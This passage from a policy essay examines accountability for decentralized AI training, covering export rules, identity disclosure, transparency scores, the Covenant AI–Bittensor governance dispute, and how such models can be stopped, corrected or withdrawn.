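| ByteDance in Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | More than 72 million | More than 6 times |

The rule counts only the computing supplied to companies from the listed countries, so Akash would have been far below the limit in 2024 even if all its customers had been Chinese companies. A marketplace would need about 2,400 A100s serving such companies to reach the limit.

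Splitting the chips among small sites may not avoid the rule, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A decentralized run fits that description fairly well, since its contributors divide the work and keep copies of the same model. If a Chinese company coordinated a run with more than 333 B200s, the rule might well apply. A marketplace fits less well, because chip owners who advertise on the same website don't necessarily share any work.

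Not asking for customers' names may not protect a marketplace under American export law. The law's definition of "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and authorities can infer this awareness when someone deliberately avoids finding out. However, the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, and a marketplace that only matches buyers with sellers may do neither.

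The rule is more likely to affect small marketplaces through their suppliers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers now refuse to supply smaller cloud companies if any of their capacity goes to Chinese firms, which is much stricter than the rule itself. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report from The Information that NVIDIA requires these companies to list their customers before it allocates any chips. NVIDIA declined to comment and has not published such a requirement, so the details are uncertain. If the reports are right, a small cloud company that rented out spare chips through an anonymous marketplace would have trouble completing the list.

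### Objections to disclosure

Many people object to identity checks because they dislike surveillance. Kembery takes this objection seriously and quotes a warning that greater visibility into AI computing "could carry significant risks to privacy and civil liberties". A database of everyone who trains models, including their home addresses, would attract both hackers and governments that harass their critics. Egan and Heim reply that cloud companies would need only their billing records and the kind of information that companies already give their banks. This answer works well for corporations, but less well for an individual contributor who has never had to give the network a name. Kembery adds that people often carry expectations of privacy from one setting to another without asking whether the reasons still apply. Fear of persecution is a much stronger reason for anonymity than a dislike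 of paperwork.

Compliance costs are also a problem for small projects. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. A startup coordinator could not afford a compliance department like a bank's. Egan and Heim would spare small projects this cost by setting a high threshold, but that would also exempt every decentralized run so far. A cheap scheme with little enforcement might not work either. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

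Identity checks can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong, such as those without the right papers. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include internet addresses in a "country of concern" and managers affiliated with research institutions there, which would put many ordinary researchers under suspicion. Kryś and colleagues think wide access to AI could help protect individuals and countries from losing economic and political power. Kembery answers that giving more people a tool is different from democracy, since voters may decide to restrict a dangerous one. The objection that identity checks exclude people is stronger for networks that accept home computers than for a run like Covenant-72B, where the price of eight B200s had already excluded far more people than a check would.

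Disclosing data raises a different conflict, because data owners join a federated run to keep their records private. Even a short description can reveal too much. If developers name a region's only clinic for a rare disease as a source, local people may be able to guess whose records were used. Disclosure laws generally require only a summary of the documents, and the clinic could give a regulator further details in confidence. That would satisfy the regulator, but a patient who wanted to know whether the model was trained on their file would still have to trust the clinic.

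### Possible compromises

Kembery suggests letting people use a marketplace anonymously up to a certain amount of computing, then asking for a name or a purpose. Authorities could shut down marketplaces that refused, as they do with online drug markets. The limit is hard to set. To identify a full-time contributor to Covenant-72B, the limit would have to be below $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That much computing took about 15,000 processor-hours, which would cost about 60,000 dollars at four dollars an hour. Hobbyists would rarely spend that much, but many startups and university laboratories would. A contributor could also stay below the limit by using several identifiers, as bank customers used to split large transactions to avoid the 10,000-dollar reporting threshold. Such splitting is now a crime, but it is hard to prosecute people for dividing their work among pseudonyms without first identifying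 them.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and perhaps where it is. Ansari mentions registries as part of a proposed international system for pausing AI development. A registry could work fairly well for B200s, which are expensive and come from a single company. But it would identify a chip's owner, not the person renting it, and it wouldn't show what the chip had computed. It would also be impractical for volunteers' home computers. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues, and tracking that many consumer devices would be far more intrusive than tracking a few thousand data-center chips.

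Networks can also require contributors to keep the same pseudonym. Bittensor's ratings and INTELLECT-2's signed addresses already let a network connect one participant's contributions and withhold rewards from cheats. A cheat can start again under a new identifier, but requiring a deposit makes this more expensive. None of these measures identifies a person whom a court could summon. An independent body could hold contributors' real names and release them only under a court order, though contributors would have to trust it to resist political pressure and keep its records secure.

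A zero-knowledge proof could reduce how much participants must disclose to the network. A contributor could prove that it held a valid identity document, was not on a sanctions list and had not registered before, without revealing its name. Proving that it had not registered before would make it harder to split work among several identifiers. Such a proof covers only a few facts, so it takes far less computation than proving a training run. But unless somebody also held the name, investigators could not find the contributor after something went wrong. Data owners could also prove that a particular record was not in their dataset, but not that the people in the dataset had consented.

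The simplest compromise is to put the duties on the coordinator alone, as the EU largely does. Contributors can then remain pseudonymous, and only one party bears the burden of compliance. The coordinator could require contributors to keep logs and publish the share who complied. It would still have to rely on what contributors reported, and the approach would fail for a run with no coordinator, if one ever appeared. For models the size of Covenant-72B, this seems better than identifying everyone, though perhaps contributors who supply an unusually large share of the work should have to give their names. The case for wider identity checks will get stronger if decentralized runs approach the frontier.

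## Are decentralized projects less accountable than closed laboratories?

New disclosure rules for open networks would be hard to defend if those networks already disclosed more than the largest laboratories do. They compare very well on training data. But publishing a great deal does not make a project answerable to anyone, and a company can face heavy penalties for what it did even if it is secretive.

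### What the laboratories disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an index that measures how much AI developers tell the public. It scores the flagship models of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

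The final average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall is probably due to a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The companies did especially badly on data and compute. On average they earned 31% of the points for how they acquired their data, 15% for the data's properties (such as its size and languages) and 26% for compute. Without IBM, the average for data properties would be about 8%. Only IBM and Writer, a company that builds AI for businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run had used, and without those two the average for compute would be 12%. OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for data properties or compute.

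Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may withhold details of their computing infrastructure because they see it as a competitive advantage.

### What the networks published

None of the 13 companies trains its flagship model on a network of independent contributors, so the index has no score for a decentralized run. The table shows what outsiders can find out about the three best-known decentralized runs. Most of the information comes from the comparison by Lidin and colleagues, and the details of INTELLECT-1's data and contributors come from Prime Intellect's model card.

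| Item | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Downloadable | Downloadable checkpoint from the first run | Downloadable intermediate, final and chat versions |
| Training text | Public corpora by name, with the share of each | FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and The Stack v2 | DCLM by name; the last 14.2 billion tokens by category |
| Amount of text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.2 trillion tokens | About 1.1 trillion tokens |
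| Training method | DiLoCo, with updates rounded to 8 bits | DeMo | SparseLoCo, with its main settings |
| Who took part | Approved contributors, some listed only by an online handle | Approved contributors | Anyone; at least 70 identifiers, no names |

The index's criteria allow a rough comparison with Covenant-72B, which would earn at least two of the five points for data properties because its developers state the amount of text and anyone can download nearly all of it. That is 40%. Writer scored the same, and only IBM scored higher. The other three points, for languages, subject areas and whether an outsider could rebuild the dataset, are arguable.

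A permissionless run does worse on the compute indicators. Nine of the 13 companies named who supplied their compute, the only compute indicator most of them met. Covenant AI couldn't meet it because it had only identifiers for its contributors. Wan and colleagues also give credit to a developer that lacks a figure, such as its energy use, but names the party that has it. A coordinator that doesn't know who its contributors are can't earn this credit either.

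The comparison is unfairly favorable to the networks, because they have much less to hide. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, likened Covenant-72B to a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. A rival would learn few secrets from its training recipe, and a small startup is an unattractive target for a copyright lawsuit. Networks also need to publish their methods to attract contributors. LLM360's K2, the conventionally trained model of similar size, is a fairer comparison, because its developers also set out to publish their data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

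Openness therefore seems to depend much more on what a developer wants than on who owns the chips. Publishing the parameters doesn't guarantee it. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the five companies with downloadable models outscored the other eight overall, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were still in the bottom half. Developers can also become less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train its model, slightly more than Covenant-72B needed, but in 2025 it gave no figure. A decentralized project with a valuable product might do the same.

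### Disclosure without accountability

Anthropic earned a quarter of the points for data acquisition and none for data properties. Yet it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. A court could order Anthropic to hand over records it had not published, and the company had the money to pay. If the same authors found their work in DCLM, they would have better public evidence against Covenant-72B's developers but could probably collect far less.

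Public disclosure helps people bring a case before a forum, in Bovens's sense, but it can't replace one. A regulator can act on a private report, but writers and users who never see it can't. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly let companies report privately.

Even an identifiable company may face a weak forum. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that executives of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and under it no public authority receives reports or imposes sanctions. The EU's AI Office has real powers over the same companies, so they are more accountable in Europe than the commitment alone would make them.

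### The problem of many hands

Decentralized training looks like a clear example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Blaming the person in charge can be unfair, since that person may have known nothing about the problem, and blaming the whole group tends to let each member avoid responsibility. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

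Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, after failures by many people who designed, tested and operated it. She added that blaming the computer, as people often do, hides the human decisions behind what it did.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh extended the argument from single organizations to chains of them in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). One company may supply the data, another the model and a third the product, and no one controls the whole chain. Each company can see only a short way along it, up to a limit the paper calls the company's "accountability horizon".

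The problem of many hands describes who makes the important decisions at a large company better than it describes who made them for Covenant-72B. Nine people wrote the model's technical report, and their team chose the data and changed the training schedule. At a frontier laboratory, hundreds of people may influence such choices, and only three of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they organize the teams that build their models. However, outsiders rarely need to know which employee made a mistake. They can sue or fine the company, whose managers have the logs and the authority to find out.

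The problem fits a network better when the fault is in the contributors' own work. A contributor whose updates counted in every round of Covenant-72B supplied about a seventeenth of the training. That contributor helped produce the model but couldn't know what the others were submitting, so by Thompson's test it would be unfair to hold it responsible for a backdoor it hadn't planted. The coordinator can withhold rewards from whoever planted it, but can't discipline them as an employer could.

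Closed laboratories and decentralized projects both have an accountability horizon. Laboratories buy text, data labeling and computing from other firms, often without naming them, and IBM was the only company in the index to disclose its sources of licensed data. But contracts and invoices connect these firms, so a court can trace the chain between them, while in a permissionless run the chain may end at a pseudonym.

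### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Covenant AI trained its model on Bittensor, a network that it didn't own. Bittensor consists of subnets, separate projects that each have an owner and a token. The network regularly issues new tokens, called emissions, and divides them among the subnets, which use them to reward contributors. Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar for pre-training, Grail for later training and Basilica for computing power.

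On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare called the promise that no single entity controlled the network a lie, The Block reported. Three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, approve changes to the network's software. Dare alleged that co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled them and made changes whenever he chose. Dare also said Steeves had punished Covenant AI by suspending its subnets' emissions, taking away its power to moderate its own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete and selling large amounts of tokens during disagreements.

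Steeves answered these four charges the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He denied that he could suspend emissions. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that this had changed their emissions just as anyone else's sale would have. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He said he wasn't sure what the charge about infrastructure meant, and that his sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. But he didn't respond to the broader charge that he controlled the keyholders.

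The price of TAO, Bittensor's main token, fell 15% within two hours of the announcement. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. Some critics called this a rug pull, in which a founder attracts investors to a token, then sells out and leaves them with the losses. TAO Daily serves Bittensor's community and isn't a neutral source, but it bases its report of the sale on public ledger records. The sale is a good reason to treat Dare's account with caution, though it doesn't show that the account is false.

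Bittensor's own documents support part of it. According to *Governance*, Bittensor's guide to the network, privileged operations go through three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation, and token holders have no on-chain vote. Even before the dispute, Bittensor's developer documentation called this a "centralized model" and explained that any two of the three keyholders could act together. A very small group therefore controlled the software. The documents don't establish whether Steeves controlled that group. To do so, he would have needed at least two of the keys or influence over the people who held them.

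Steeves may also have had power that no rule gave him. The owner of another subnet, known as Fish, claimed that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, given Dare the ownership key to Templar for free and donated startup money. If so, Dare depended on Steeves as a patron and investor. Steeves's defense that he had no privileges beyond those of other token holders doesn't rule this out. It also somewhat shifts the blame to the software, since a formula changed the emissions automatically but Steeves made the sale that triggered it.

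Some users complained that Covenant AI had left without telling its community first, but contributors had little power over Dare or Steeves. They could sell their tokens or stop contributing, which might hurt either man financially but couldn't force him to explain himself.

The dispute provides evidence about who controlled the network but very little about the model. Neither side suggested that Steeves had tampered with Covenant-72B's training, and nothing in the dispute casts doubt on the published data or parameters. Formal and actual control can also differ in companies. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

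Bittensor has since changed how people gain control of subnets, but apparently not who controls the network. Bittensor's *Releases* shows that a July 2026 upgrade tied ownership of a subnet to "conviction", roughly a measure of how many tokens someone has locked up for the long term. In August, Bittensor set the threshold for a takeover at 18%. Contributors could use this rule to replace a coordinator that had abandoned them, but a wealthy outsider could also use it to take over a subnet, so control of a training run might change hands halfway through.

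Steeves had said that a new system for governing the whole network would arrive over the summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. But Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on August 3, describes it as not yet deployed, and the list of releases through October doesn't include it. Under the plan, a curated group of at most 20 people could propose changes. A change approved by two of the three keyholders would take effect automatically unless a group of up to 32 subnet owners and large token holders cancelled it with a 51% vote. The proposers could also vote to cut off emissions to abusive subnets. This would turn the power that Dare accused Steeves of using into an official procedure, which is at least easier to challenge than a private decision.

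### Stopping, correcting and withdrawing a model

Covenant-72B's training would have been easy to stop, even though it was described as trustless. Covenant AI could have shut down its validator, Cloudflare could have closed the storage accounts that carried the updates, and two Bittensor keyholders could have changed the network's software. The contributors had full copies of the model and could have tried to continue, but they would have needed a new validator and probably a new source of rewards.

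Once a model is in use, the options depend mainly on who holds its parameters.

| Arrangement | Who can correct it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | The laboratory, for all its users at once | The laboratory |
| Downloadable model, from a company or a network | Anyone, but only in their own copy | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Model that a network holds in slices | Participants who agree to update their slices | The holders of every copy of any one slice |

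A closed laboratory has the most control, though users may not notice what it changes. All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, but six don't disclose how they number and retire model versions.

Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, however it was trained. This applies to Covenant AI's Covenant-72B and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B alike. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments still have some control over such models, because anyone who wants to run one at scale needs specialized chips, usually in a large data center. Their argument holds for a business with millions of users, but not for one person who wants help with something harmful. Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on a single B200 GPU, and about 36 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on two high-end gaming cards.

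Kryś and colleagues are more worried about Long's "No-Off Problem", since a true peer-to-peer network would have no obvious point where a government could intervene. But a model held in slices might be easier to destroy than a downloadable one like Covenant-72B, which stays available as long as a single hidden copy survives. Suppose a network divides a model into 16 slices and ten participants hold each slice. If all ten holders of one slice went offline before anyone else could copy it, the other 150 participants would be left with a useless model. Old backups wouldn't help if the network kept changing the model's parameters, as Pluralis proposes. The hard part would be finding the ten, because the network conceals who holds which slice.

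A fault could be harder to correct in a sliced network than anywhere else. Users of Covenant-72B can retrain their own copies, and a laboratory's customers can at least complain to the laboratory. Users of a sliced model would have to persuade a network of strangers to change it, and those strangers might earn money from the model as it is.

### A check on concentrated power

A laboratory that can correct or withdraw a model for everyone can also decide who may use it, what it costs and which questions it will answer. If only a few companies had good models, they could become powerful enough to influence the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Supporters of decentralization want people to have an alternative to those companies. Mike Masnick makes this case in an August 2026 post under Techdirt's *decentralization* tag. He agrees with Mark Zuckerberg that "extreme concentration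 of power" is dangerous even when safety is the justification, but doesn't trust Zuckerberg to provide the alternative.

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), from the Decentralization Research Center, concludes that such alternatives can be useful without matching the best models. It draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. The interviewees build or study these alternatives, so they may be optimistic, but the report acknowledges that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated.

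A harder objection to answer is that control can stay concentrated even when the chips are spread out. If a small group runs the network, as at Covenant AI and Bittensor, its members still hold concentrated power and face less public scrutiny than the head of a large company. If the network has no one in charge, nobody can be made to fix a harmful model.

This objection is convincing against the idea that a network governs itself just because anyone can join. It is weaker against the more modest hope that people will have an alternative. When Covenant AI fell out with Bittensor, neither side could take Covenant-72B away from the people who had downloaded it, whereas a customer cut off by a closed laboratory loses the model at once. But that protection comes from publishing the parameters, which a company with a single data center can also do. Decentralized training would matter more as a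 check on power if the companies that now publish their models stopped doing so, a possibility that Kryś and colleagues raise. At present, the networks could replace those companies' models only with ones that are years behind.
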